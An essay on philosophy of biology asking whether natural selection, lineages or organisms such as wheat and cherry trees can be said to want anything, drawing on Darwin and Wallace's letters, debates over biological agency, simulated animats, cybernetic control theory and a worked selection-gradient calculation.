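# Can selection processes want anything, and does a stronger want have larger effects?

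## What people mean when they say that wheat or evolution wants something

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. People often describe this process, and the plants and animals it has shaped, as wanting things: wheat wants to be eaten, genes want to be copied, evolution wants people to crave sugar. Scientists do this too. In *Agential thinking*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2021) describes talk of agents as "positively rampant" in evolutionary biology and adds that many biologists call it metaphor when pressed.

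Saying that wheat or evolution wants something raises two questions. Can a process that feels nothing, and only keeps some variants and loses others, have wants or any other kind of agency? And does the strength of a want depend on how much its outcome changes the world? Both questions arise when someone says that evolution "really wants" humans to eat sugar. The speaker has credited evolution with a want and has probably judged its strength by the size of the result.

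### How a fruit becomes sweet

A thrush swallows a wild cherry, digests the flesh and drops the stone some way from the tree. Arrangements of this kind are common. In the tropics an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of plant species have fleshy fruits adapted to dispersal by vertebrates, according to *Fruit Traits Reflect Adaptation to Dispersers Along a Tropical Elevational Gradient* (2025). The timing tends to suit the plant. Sugar rises as a fruit ripens, so animals get a high reward just when the seeds are ready to leave, as Poirier, Luzardo and colleagues (2026), in *Which Fruit Traits Correlate Reliably With Sugar Content*, explain. They followed bananas, mangoes and black currants over 16 days. The bananas, and to a lesser extent the mangoes, grew softer and more odorous as they sweetened, while the currants grew softer and darker but lost odour. An animal can therefore often judge the sugar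 before biting, though not by the same cue in every plant. (The bananas and mangoes came from a supermarket in Calgary, so the measurements describe ripening and not how ripening evolved.)

We can explain a cherry tree's fruit by selection, without saying that the tree wants the thrush to eat it. The explanation starts with three conditions: trees vary in their fruit, their offspring inherit some of that variation, and trees with certain fruit leave more offspring than others.

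Selection can favour sweeter fruit only if trees differ in the sweetness of their fruit, their offspring inherit the difference, and trees with sweeter fruit leave more offspring. *Intrinsic and extrinsic drivers of intraspecific variation in seed dispersal* (Schupp, Zwolak and colleagues, 2019) reports that individual plants of the same species differ in the sugar content of their fruit, and that fruit-eating animals can taste the difference. The evidence it cites on inheritance concerns fruit size, which can be highly heritable. Birds favoured the sweeter plants in two of the species reviewed, a hackberry and an elder, but fruit-eaters preferred plants of intermediate sweetness in a small tropical tree, *Henriettea succosa*.

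An animal's choices are not enough to produce selection. Schupp and colleagues note that dispersers of the mahaleb cherry strongly preferred smaller fruits, but nearly all of that preference was among fruits on the same tree. Their preference between trees was weak and inconsistent. A bird that takes the smaller cherries from every tree gives no tree an advantage over its neighbours, however strong its preference.

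To illustrate all three conditions together, suppose that one tree in a hundred bears sweeter fruit, that seedlings inherit the sweetness exactly, and that sweet trees leave on average 10% more surviving offspring than plain ones. The ratio of sweet trees to plain ones then grows by 10% each generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches about 1 to 1 after 48 generations. After another 48, only about one tree in a hundred is plain. The proportions change even though each bird still eats what it likes and each tree still bears the fruit that its genes and soil allow.

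The same pattern occurs well beyond fruit. A selection process is any process in which things that vary persist or leave copies at different rates because of their traits, which changes the traits of the whole population. Both wheat in a farmer's field and cherries in a wood meet this definition.

### Whose want it would be

A want, in the broadest sense, is a state or tendency directed at an outcome. An agent is something that acts to bring about outcomes, as opposed to something that merely has effects. The sun warms the Earth, and life depends on the warmth, but hardly anyone now supposes that the sun shines in order to keep things alive. Philosophers disagree about what has to be present before there is a want or an agent, and some of that disagreement comes from people having different owners in mind. When someone looks at the sweet cherry and says that something "wants" the fruit eaten,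 the want could belong to any of these:

- The process of selection itself. In popular culture, as Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, remarks, "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst.
- The lineage, meaning the line of descent that runs from ancestral cherry trees to living ones and changes along the way. Robert Spengler's book *Nature's Greatest Success: how plants evolved to exploit humanity*, which Eat This Podcast has featured, has an owner of this kind in its subtitle, and so does the claim that wheat domesticated people.
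- A single organism, such as this cherry tree, or a single gene inside it. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) made the gene a familiar candidate, although Dawkins insists that genes have no actual desires.
- The animal or person doing the eating. Most people accept wants here without argument. Not quite everyone does: Veit points out that the reasoning of the philosopher Alex Rosenberg would remove beliefs and desires from human beings too.

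Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes two types of agential thinking. Type 1 treats the products of selection, such as organisms and genes, as agents, and type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent. Lineages do not fit neatly into either type.

The supposed wants have different objects as well as different owners. The thrush wants sugar and has no interest in cherry trees. If the lineage wants anything, it is presumably more cherry trees, and the bird's meal is only a means to that. Someone can therefore consistently accept that the thrush wants something and deny that the lineage does, or the reverse. The same kind of dispute arises over whether a person's craving for sugar is the person's own want or evolution's.

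### What the verb could mean

The word "want" is as vague as its subject. In one sense, a want is a feeling, so only a sentient creature can have one. A creature is sentient if it can feel, meaning that there is something it is like to be that creature. If the thrush wants the cherry in this sense, it feels hunger.

A want can also be an inner state that steers behaviour. Something in the thrush makes it search for food when its reserves run low and stop once it has fed. That description would hold even if the bird felt nothing, so it leaves open whether an unfeeling thing could have wants of this sort.

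"Wants" may also be shorthand for a longer statement that doesn't mention wanting, such as "trees with sweeter fruit left more descendants, so most living trees have sweet fruit." Biologists often speak this way on purpose. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Okasha, describes treating organisms "as if" they were agents as a way to aid understanding without settling whether they really have the attributes of agents. The same treatment may cover genes and groups, but usually not the evolutionary process.

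People say that things want something so readily that it is hard to tell what a given speaker means by it. Veit describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animated clip of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a larger box. The viewers attributed goals and intentions to the shapes. If people do this for triangles, the fact that it feels natural to say wheat wants something is only weak evidence that it does.

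People also sometimes confuse talk of wants with the weaker claim that a trait has a purpose. Many philosophers of biology accept that claim, in the sense that the trait exists because of what it did for earlier organisms. On that view, the cherry's sugar is *for* attracting animals in the way that a heart is for pumping blood and not for making a beating sound. To say that the tree, or selection, *chose* the sugar in order to attract animals is a further claim, and Veit holds that it needs its own justification. A writer can slip from one claim to the other within a sentence. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin explained the cherry's beauty as a guide to birds and beasts "that the fruit may be devoured". By the last edition, "that" had become "in order that", as the side-by-side texts at Darwin Online show.

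### What "how strongly" could mean

Felt intensity is how strongly the owner experiences a want, such as how sharp the thrush's hunger is, if the thrush feels any. Motivational strength is how much the want pushes its owner to act. An observer can measure it by the effort or risk the owner accepts, such as how far the bird will fly for a cherry or how exposed a clearing it will cross. The two probably rise and fall together much of the time, but the definitions don't require this.

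Neither measure obviously applies to a process that feels nothing and makes no effort. For selection, biologists measure the selection coefficient, *s*, the proportional advantage in reproduction per generation of one variant over another. The sweet trees in the example above had an *s* of 0.1. People who say that evolution "strongly" wants something may mean that *s* is large, or only that the result is conspicuous.

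Equally strong wants can also have effects of very different sizes. For example, two equally hungry thrushes might each eat one cherry. One drops the stone under the parent tree, where it dies in the shade. The other drops it on an island that has never had a cherry tree, and a century later the island has a wood. The birds wanted their cherries equally and made the same effort, but the second had more leverage, which is the amount of change in the world that follows from a given amount of effort. This example does not show that the strength of a want and the size of its effect are independent in general, since hungrier birds may well carry more stones.

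### Darwin, Wallace and the chooser

People have argued about whether selection implies a selector for nearly as long as the theory has existed. Darwin used the term "natural selection" in the *Origin* (1859) partly to connect the process with how breeders pick the animals and plants they like best. The comparison helped many readers, but it also led some of them to look for someone doing the selecting in nature.

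Darwin added a passage to the third edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1861) to answer complaints about natural selection, as Darwin Online's comparison of the editions shows. Some readers had thought that natural selection causes variation. Others took the word "selection" to imply that animals consciously choose to change, and objected that natural selection could not apply to plants because plants have no volition. Some also accused Darwin of treating natural selection "as an active power or Deity".

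Darwin granted that "natural selection", taken literally, is a misnomer, or in the wording of 1869 a "false term", a change that Darwin Online also records. He defended the term by arguing that other sciences talk in the same way. Chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, though no acid elects the base it combines with, and nobody objected when an author wrote that gravity rules the movements of the planets. By "Nature" he meant the combined working and results of many natural laws, not a person, and by a law he meant just a regular order of events that people had observed. He expected that readers would forget such superficial objections with a little familiarity.

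In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the theory of natural selection independently, told Darwin that many intelligent people still could not see that natural selection acts by itself. He cited a recent article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* that accused Darwin of failing to see that natural selection needs "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'". He also cited the French philosopher Paul Janet, who, according to a review Wallace had read, considered thought and direction essential to natural selection.

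Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", Darwin's constant comparison with human breeders, and his habit of personifying Nature. He proposed using "survival of the fittest" instead, a phrase Herbert Spencer had introduced in 1864. Wallace called it "the plain expression of the facts", and "natural selection" a partly incorrect metaphor for them, since Nature kills off bad variations more than it picks good ones. He thought nobody could say that the fittest need an intelligent chooser to survive. In the letter he also pointed out that Darwin used "natural selection" in two senses, sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the change it produces.

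Janet's second objection was that the right variation would have to turn up by coincidence each time conditions changed, and that this coincidence would have to recur almost without limit. Wallace replied that every part of every species is always varying, so useful variations are already there and nothing has to supply them when conditions change.

Wallace had trouble following his own advice. He admitted that he too was "very apt" to personify Nature, and he does so in the letter. In the *Origin*, Darwin wrote that breeders select for their own benefit, while Nature selects for that "of the being which she tends". Wallace's revision of this sentence adds "survival of the fittest" but still describes Nature as tending living things. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he was more thorough in private, going through a copy of the first edition to cross out "natural selection" and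 pencil in Spencer's phrase.

Within days, Darwin, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July [1866]*, agreed about the advantages of Spencer's phrase and called the point about the two senses "unanswerable", but thought that Wallace had overstated how much everything varies. His main objection to the new phrase was that it "cannot be used as a substantive governing a verb". One can write that natural selection preserves the sweeter cherry, but hardly that the survival of the fittest preserves it. The objection is about more than style, because Wallace disliked the old term for putting a doer in front of the verb, and Darwin found it useful for nearly the same reason.

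Darwin still saw some advantage in using the word "selection" for both natural and artificial selection, and doubted whether a term so widely used at home and abroad could now be withdrawn. He joked in the letter that its fate would have to depend on the survival of the fittest. He was also unsure whether any wording would have prevented people from misreading the theory, since they still misunderstood Malthus on population.

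Darwin eventually used both terms. The fifth edition of the *Origin* (1869) has "survival of the fittest" beside "natural selection" in the heading of its fourth chapter, and the editors of Wallace's letter count thirteen uses of the new phrase in the text. Many readers misunderstood this phrase too, taking "fittest" to mean strongest or healthiest. Darwin left the sentence about Nature and the being she tends unchanged in every edition.

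## The view that wanting needs a mind or a living body

Many philosophers and biologists would say that selection wants nothing, but for different reasons. Some hold that only a creature with a mind can want anything. Others hold that any living thing might have wants, because it has to keep itself going and can fail. The two groups disagree about whether a wheat plant could want anything, since it has a living body but no mind. Natural selection has neither, so it seems to want nothing on either view. The reasons still need checking, because some of them would also imply that creatures we normally credit with wants have none.

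### Agency as a psychological idea

In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and his colleague Richard Gawne argue for reserving the term "agency" for things with minds. They reject the claim that every organism, including bacteria and plants, is an agent. They think the term is borrowed from human life, where it is tied to intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and applied to organisms in which nobody can say what those words would refer to.

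DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms tend towards some outcomes, such as finding food or fighting off an infection, and explain this by selection. Humans can also picture goals, including ones that do nothing for reproduction, such as winning a game. Apart from adaptation and these mental goals, DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that needs to be called "agency".

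Their main argument is that we can't infer a goal from behaviour. If a stem cell fails to develop into a specialised cell and dies, for example, we can't tell from this whether dying was its goal. Reaching the same state repeatedly from different starting points doesn't make that state a goal either, since animals reliably reach death and most of them stay close to the ground, and neither of these looks like a goal. We can ask a person what their goal is, but with a stem cell we have only the outcome, and explaining the outcome by a goal that we inferred from it is circular.

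DiFrisco and Gawne also object that biological agency is a concept without a research program. A researcher who wants to know why wounds heal can block a signalling molecule and see whether the wound still closes, but she can't remove the body's agency and leave everything else in place. She also can't use the claim that the body pursues healing to predict when healing will go wrong, as it does when a tumour forms.

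DiFrisco and Gawne write about organisms, but their reasoning implies that selection has no wants either. Selection has no mind in which to picture a goal. It also isn't an adaptation, because it didn't evolve by leaving more copies than rival processes. They use selection to explain why organisms seem to have goals, and this explanation doesn't require selection to have goals of its own.

However, restricting agency to minds casts doubt on whether a thrush can want a cherry. DiFrisco and Gawne would grant agency only to humans and possibly to other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay by the science writer Philip Ball, DiFrisco says that nobody can test whether organisms devise their own goals unless the organisms can report their mental states. A baby reaching for a toy can't report anything, but its parents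 still have good evidence that it wants the toy, because it protests when they take it away.

Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'* accepts that selection gave organisms their goals but denies that this explains the goals away. Ball takes a sentence in which DiFrisco and Gawne equate goal-directedness with adaptation, and substitutes the words "appetite" and "hunger". Animals get hungry because hunger helped their ancestors to survive. That doesn't make hunger a mere metaphor for natural selection, nor does it explain how the brain registers hunger or what the animal does about it. A hungry fox that sees a hare may chase it, stay with its cubs or decide that the hare isn't worth the effort. We could call any of these choices adaptive afterwards, so the word alone doesn't let us predict which one the fox will make.

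Ball concedes that the worry about circularity is a good one. He answers that circuits in the fox's brain guide the chase, and researchers can study them whether or not the fox catches the hare.

This is a good reply to the claim that goal-directedness in simpler animals is only adaptation. It is weaker as a defence of the word "agency", since a biologist could study the fox's brain without using that word. It also doesn't support the idea that selection has wants. Selection has no inner machinery in which we could look for a goal, as we can in a fox. It consists only of organisms living, breeding and dying. When Ball writes that "evolution introduces goals", he means that evolution produces creatures that have goals.

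The two sides also disagree about Heider and Simmel's animated triangles. DiFrisco and Gawne think the viewers saw intentions where there were none. Ball thinks the viewers detected the real intentions of Heider and Simmel, who had planned the movements to suggest a story, but wrongly attributed them to the triangles. Even if Ball is right, the experiment doesn't support seeing intentions behind a wild cherry, because the cherry had no animator.

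### Whether a want has to be felt

Some people go further and say that wanting requires feeling. A thirsty woman has a dry mouth and growing discomfort, then relief when she drinks. Without any feeling, all that remains is a body that moves towards water, and on this view we call that a want only because we remember what thirst is like. The view also offers a simple account of why wants matter. If nobody suffers when a want goes unmet, it is hard to see who is worse off.

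On this view selection wants nothing, wheat wants nothing unless plants turn out to feel, and the thrush's case depends on whether birds do.

One reply is that feeling and wanting can each exist without the other. Suppose a woman loses all feeling overnight but keeps her memory, intelligence and plans. She carries on restoring an old boat, turns down an offer for it, and looks for a doctor who can bring her feelings back. It would be odd to say that she no longer wants to finish the boat. If she instead kept every sensation but lost every preference and plan, she would still have experiences but would want nothing.

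A defender of the strict view can question these imaginary cases. Perhaps nobody could choose as she does without feeling anything. Her search for a doctor may also move us only because we ourselves value feeling, in which case we wouldn't sympathize with a creature that had never felt anything and had no wish to.

A related argument is about whether unfelt goals would count morally. Most of us would respect a patient's wish to hear a grim diagnosis even if she would be happier not knowing, so we already give weight to something other than how she will feel. A defender of the view can answer that the patient is still someone who feels, and that a wish deserves respect only when a feeling creature holds it. It is hard to say what feeling adds if it doesn't affect which wishes we honour, but it is also hard to feel any duty to a being for which nothing is pleasant or unpleasant.

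Even if unfelt goals count as wants, that barely strengthens the case that selection wants anything. The woman with the boat has a plan, weighs an offer against it and changes course when she learns something new, while selection does none of these things.

### A body that keeps itself going

In 2022, the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh proposed an account of agency that requires neither feeling nor thought. As Quanta Magazine reports, they count a living system as an agent if it helps keep itself alive and functioning by adjusting its structure and behaviour to its conditions. A wheat plant that closes its leaf pores during a dry week, and so loses less water, would be an agent in this sense.

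Sultan and her colleagues describe a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains by making adaptive responses. DiFrisco and Gawne ask what "adaptive" means, and their best example is the antechinus, a small marsupial. In the breeding season the males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and soon die. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. Since the behaviour shortens the male's life, we can call it adaptive only by counting his offspring, but then selection explains the behaviour and agency seems to add nothing.

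Sultan replies in Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne have misunderstood the proposal. She sees "nothing supra-materialistic or otherwise spooky" in it. She uses "agency" to mean the physical outcome of natural processes, "expressing neither conscious desire nor intentionality", and thinks biologists can test for it. She and her colleagues also reject the charge that they argue in a circle by saying that an organism did something because of its agency.

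Her reply addresses the suspicion of mysticism but not the antechinus. It also narrows the disagreement about wanting. If agency expresses no conscious desire, a wheat plant can have agency in Sultan's sense and still want nothing in the psychological sense DiFrisco and Gawne mean. The remaining dispute is largely about whether "agency" is a useful name for what the plant does.

Ball thinks the name can be useful, and gives the example of animals that try a new food or move to a new habitat. No gene makes them eat that particular food, but once they do, selection may start to favour different inherited traits. Biologists call this behavioural drive. DiFrisco could answer that the animals' brains explain why they explore, but the change in behaviour would still come before the selection.

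Other writers say more about what would make a goal the organism's own. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, holds that an agent can act in the world "for reasons [of its own]". *Naturalising Agent Causation*, a 2022 paper by Mitchell and Henry Potter, helps explain what "its own" might mean. A rock lasts without doing anything, because it is hard and chemically inert, but an organism lasts only because its parts keep rebuilding the conditions that hold the whole together. A wheat plant therefore has something at stake in a drought, since it will die if it can't keep this work going. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) likewise treats self-maintenance as the minimum for acting on one's own behalf.

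The philosopher Álvaro Moreno adds that organisms can change the conditions around them as well as detect and respond to them. An animal can do this by moving somewhere else. A wheat plant grows roots into wetter soil and shades the weeds beneath it, so on a generous reading it meets Moreno's requirement too.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, set a higher bar. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it what it is while matter passes through it, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It becomes an agent only when it also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. (They add a fourth condition, open-endedness, for systems that can remake what they are able to sense and do.)

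They draw these distinctions because returning to a stable state is too easy a test, one that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all pass. The thermostat keeps to a temperature that someone else chose, while the cell maintains an organisation that it produces itself and needs in order to exist.

Winter wheat is a harder case under this scheme. It needs several weeks of cold before it will flower, which stops it from flowering in a warm spell before winter. López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation to come from within the organism. The wheat seems to anticipate winter, but a sceptic could say that it is only carrying out a response that selection built.

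### Why wheat may pass and selection fails

*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) suggests a thought experiment for deciding whether something could have goals. It asks whether the thing could maintain itself and reproduce if someone moved it from its place to somewhere else in its normal environment. If it could do so only when someone fitted it back into a particular slot in a larger system, any goal probably belongs to the larger system.

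A human gene fails the test because, if moved at random within a cell's nucleus, it would generally not get copied. Its copying depends on machinery that works at particular positions on the DNA. Tissues and organs mostly fail too, since a skin graft needs a blood supply and a heart has to be reconnected. An autonomous retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that carries the code for the enzymes that copy it to other places in the genome, can pass within a cell. Most whole organisms pass, including plants, and so do honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move.

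For Bourrat and Barron, passing the test only makes something a candidate for having goals, in a weak sense that allows physics and chemistry, in principle, to explain everything it does. They also admit that the choice of a "normal environment" is partly arbitrary. This affects wheat, because modern wheat relies on people to sow its grain. Still, the plant needs water, light and soil from the field, but not one exact position in it.

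So a wheat plant may have goals in this weak sense, but the test gives little support to the saying that wheat wants to be eaten. Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of surviving and reproducing, and a grain that is eaten will do neither. The saying makes more sense as a claim about the lineage, which has spread because people eat most of the grain and sow the rest.

The lineage is a poor candidate under this test, though a better one than selection. If a farmer moved a whole stand of wheat to another field, it would keep growing and setting seed because each plant maintains itself. The plants mostly compete for the same light and water rather than keeping one another alive, as bees in a colony do.

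Bourrat and Barron don't apply their test to selection, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because selection has no body and no boundary that separates it from the trees, the birds and the weather.

Selection also has nothing to keep alive. Once the sweet cherry trees of the earlier example have replaced the last plain one, selection between the two kinds stops, because it has used up the variation it depends on. An animal that runs out of food looks for more, but selection does nothing to replace the lost variation. Mutation may produce plain trees again, though not because they ran out.

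Selection also fails the stricter requirements. The trees and birds change their surroundings, and selection is not a separate thing acting alongside them. Selection doesn't anticipate anything either. A sweeter variant spreads because of the offspring it leaves now, even if a future change in the local birds will make sweetness useless. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the purposiveness they find in organisms doesn't imply that evolution is heading toward a predetermined end.

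### Simulated creatures that look purposeful

If goals depend on how a thing is organised, watching its behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it has any. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) illustrates this problem with "animats", simulated creatures that move left and right while blocks fall towards them one at a time. To score well, an animat must catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain is a network of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them.

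The researchers ran 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations. The animats began with no connections in their brains, and in each generation a program favoured the better scorers and introduced random mutations. In 13 of the 50 runs, the animats finished with perfect scores. An observer could say that these animats were trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and this would perfectly describe their behaviour.

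The successful animats' brains were wired differently. In six of the 13 runs, they had evolved connections that loop back. In one example, the two hidden elements affect each other. In a brain without loops, signals run one way, from the sensors to the motors.

Albantakis compares the two designs using Φ, a measure from integrated information theory, which is a theory of consciousness. Roughly, Φ is the least information about a system's own causes and effects that would be lost by dividing the system into parts. The one-way brains have a Φ of zero because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. Albantakis calls the one-way example a "cascade of switches" in which any boundary an observer draws is arbitrary. In the looped example, the two hidden elements form a small unit with a Φ above zero. Both kinds of animat catch and avoid the blocks equally well.

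Albantakis concludes that to find out whether a goal means anything to a system, we have to look at what the system is, not only what it does. Many researchers dispute integrated information theory, so the exact dividing line is open to question. The looped animats may not have goals either; Albantakis thinks they are still a long way from having them. But the experiment shows that two creatures can behave equally purposefully while having very different internal structures. So a wheat plant's purposeful behavior isn't enough to show that it has goals of its own.

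The experiment is also an unusually clear case of selection, because we know that the researchers set the goal by choosing the scoring rule. The program that favoured the high scorers worked much as selection does in nature, and few people would say that the program wanted the blocks caught.

### Function, agency and human hunger

In a draft paper, *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (2023), Hugh Desmond takes up the challenge that an organism doing what selection shaped it to do may not be acting as an agent. Many writers define agency as the capacity for goal-directed behaviour. But selection can explain much of that behaviour, and where it does, we don't need agency to explain it too. On this reasoning, such behaviour is only function, like the beating of a heart.

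Desmond puts the point formally. Suppose that whatever an organism senses fixes what it does, so that

B = *f*(Γ)

where Γ is the combination of sensory inputs and B is the behaviour. If we could write *f* as a list of commands of the form "if you sense this, do that", selection could have built up the list over many generations. The organism would then resemble a robot lawnmower, which steers itself around a garden but doesn't decide what to do there. Winter wheat, with its rule about cold weeks, fits this description well.

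Defenders of goal-directed agency can answer that perhaps no list of commands could capture *f*, or that an organism might respond well to a situation that none of its ancestors ever met, for which selection can't have prepared it. Desmond thinks that such answers may succeed, but that if agency lies in dealing with novelty, pursuing goals is no longer what is special about it.

The argument also applies to human wants, since selection shaped hunger, thirst and the love of parents for their children. If this is enough to turn behaviour into mere function, then a man who makes himself lunch because he is hungry isn't acting as an agent, which is hard to believe. He gets hungry because hunger helped his ancestors survive, but he is still the one who is hungry, so explaining a want by selection doesn't show that it isn't his. Ball makes much the same point when he says that selection delivers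 our goals and doesn't explain them away.

Desmond suggests that agency arises when inherited goals conflict and don't settle what to do, and he doesn't conclude that humans lack it. His example is a gazelle that is feeding when a lion approaches. Selection has given it a tendency to eat and a tendency to flee, and at a certain distance from the lion neither outweighs the other. The gazelle may look from a better angle, or move a little way off to see whether the lion follows, before it stays or runs. Desmond calls this breaking a symmetry. He acknowledges the worry that a rock balanced on a ledge also breaks a symmetry when the wind tips it over, although only the gazelle acts to find out more.

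This works better as an account of decisions than of wants, because wants must already exist before they can conflict. Suppose a hungry mother has one portion of food left and a child who hasn't eaten. Selection shaped both her hunger and her care for the child, and neither determines what she does, so the decision is hers in a way that a reflex isn't. But she wanted the food before any conflict arose, and she wants breakfast even on days when there is plenty for everyone.

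Desmond describes evolution by natural selection as "a long process of pre-decision", but that doesn't make selection an agent. In his analogy, a judge who reads each sentence off a fixed table doesn't deliberate, but the lawmaker who drew up the table did. If the gazelle merely follows inherited rules, selection might seem to be the lawmaker. But a lawmaker thinks about possible cases before writing the rules, and selection never compared running early with running late. Some gazelles ran too late and lions ate them, and others ran in time and had young. Gazelles could therefore come to run from lions without anyone wanting them to, whereas the lawnmower cuts grass because an engineer wanted it to.

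## The view that steering towards an outcome is enough

Perhaps wanting requires neither a mind nor a living body. Some writers hold that to want something is just to keep steering towards it despite obstacles, with or without feeling anything. We usually decide that a thrush wants a cherry by watching it fly round a branch that blocks its way, or look for another cherry when a blackbird takes the first. Selection has a better chance of counting as wanting something on this view, because it moves populations towards some forms and away from others.

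### Purpose as the correction of errors

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, presents an early version of the view. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between the current state and a goal.

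Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that not all machines have purposes. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the hands aren't heading for any final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, on their view, because signals from the target correct its course as it travels. In this process, called negative feedback, the size and direction of the current error control what the torpedo does next, in a way that reduces the error. The present error causes each correction, so the torpedo's purpose doesn't require a future event to cause an earlier one. Scientists had grown suspicious of purposes partly because they seemed to require this.

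A household thermostat is a simpler control system, meaning a system that senses a variable, compares it with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F (about 21°C to 23°C). It contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so it bends as the temperature changes. If someone opens a window in January and the air cools to 70°F, the strip bends far enough to trip a switch that turns on the heater. As the air warms, the strip bends back and the heater goes off. If the house gets too hot, the strip bends far enough the other way to turn on the air conditioning.

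The thermostat has no picture of a warm house and doesn't predict anything. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater all day without detecting the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares still call what it does a very simple form of "wantlike" behaviour. They also point out that a house with a thermostat stays at almost the same temperature on cold days as on mild ones, but burns much more gas on the cold days.

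Some control systems also predict where their target will be. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast an amoeba, which only follows what it is reacting to, with a cat that runs to where a mouse is going to be. They also compare patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, to a machine that overshoots its target and then overcorrects. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

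The patient obviously wants to drink, although he keeps wetting his shirt instead. So the view needs a small change. It has to say that a system wants the state its corrections aim at, even if those corrections are bad and reliably produce a different state.

### Whether food wants to be eaten

In *Patterns of Refactored Agency* (2012), the software developer Mike Travers attributes wants to many more things. He recommends imagining agency in unusual places: "The food in the fridge wants to be eaten", a book wants you to read it and the mess in the sink wants you to clean it up. He thinks of agency as a way of talking that we can't do without, and not necessarily as a basic feature of the universe. He suggests reversing a familiar story, so that the potato chips do something to you instead of you eating them. He says this can make people notice how much their surroundings influence them.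 He also finds it easier to dismiss a distraction when he treats it as an agent, perhaps because we have practice at resisting other agents. He warns, though, that people who see themselves as passive victims of everything around them may come to feel helpless.

When someone linked to the essay on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter replied that agency means "control systems". The commenter argued that the book and the food can't want anything, and that only the reader and the eater act, even if the eater is a rat or a bacterium. The commenter also said that seeing agency where there is none makes our picture of the world less accurate, as when people take a hurricane for God's wrath.

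We can test the claim about the food by putting something in the way. If a carton of milk hides the last slice of pie, a hungry man moves the carton. If the man goes to bed, the pie does nothing to get him back. Only the man corrects for obstacles to the eating, so on the control view only he wants the pie eaten. Travers's advice may still help someone on a diet, whether or not the claim is true.

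In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin similarly argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive. A driver on a windy road, for example, turns the wheel as much as needed to keep seeing the car in the middle of the lane.

Another LessWrong reader thought Travers might have a point about online temptations, because they evolve to get better at grabbing attention. The commenter replied that the strategies that evolve belong to the people whose job is to tempt us. This is often right, but not always. Suppose a website generates a hundred headlines at random, automatically keeps the ones people click, and makes slightly altered copies of those. After a month the headlines may be very hard to resist, although nobody planned their wording. The owner wanted clicks, and no single headline controls anything. If control is what matters, we have to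 ask whether the process that kept some headlines and dropped others controls anything.

### How selection closes a gap

Selection can certainly look as though it is correcting an error. Suppose that late frosts become more common, so that the best date for wild cherry trees to flower moves 12 days later. Trees that flower too early lose their blossom, and trees that flower too late don't ripen their fruit in time. Biologists often describe this with a bell-shaped curve,

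W(x) = exp(−(x − θ)² / 2ω²)

where x is the date on which a tree flowers, W(x) is its expected number of offspring relative to a tree with perfect timing, and θ is the best date, or optimum. The width of the curve is ω, and a narrow curve means that trees pay heavily for small errors.

If the flowering dates in the population also follow a bell curve, the average date *z* changes each generation by

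Δz = V_A / (ω² + V_P) × (θ − z)

Here V_P is the total variance in flowering date, including differences due to soil and shade. V_A, the additive genetic variance, is the part due to the summed effects of genes, which makes offspring resemble their parents. The formula comes from averaging W over all the trees. The logarithm of this average rises towards the optimum with a slope of (θ − z)/(ω² + V_P), and multiplying the slope by V_A gives the part of the change that the next generation inherits. This is a version of the breeder's equation, which relates the response to selection to heritability. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* draws attention to V_P in the denominator, which means that selection picks out the right genes less efficiently when more of the differences between individuals come from their surroundings.

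Let one unit be three days, which is the standard deviation of flowering dates in this imaginary wood, so that V_P = 1. Let V_A = 0.5 and ω² = 9. A tree one unit from the optimum then leaves about 95% as many offspring as a perfectly timed one, and a tree three units away leaves about 61%. The formula gives

0.5 / (9 + 1) = 0.05

so selection closes 5% of the remaining gap each generation. The gap starts at four units, or 12 days. The average moves by 0.2 units in the first generation and 0.19 in the second. After *t* generations the fraction of the gap that remains is 0.95 to the power *t*, which falls to one half in about 14 generations. By then the trees flower about six days too early on average, and after another 14 about three days.

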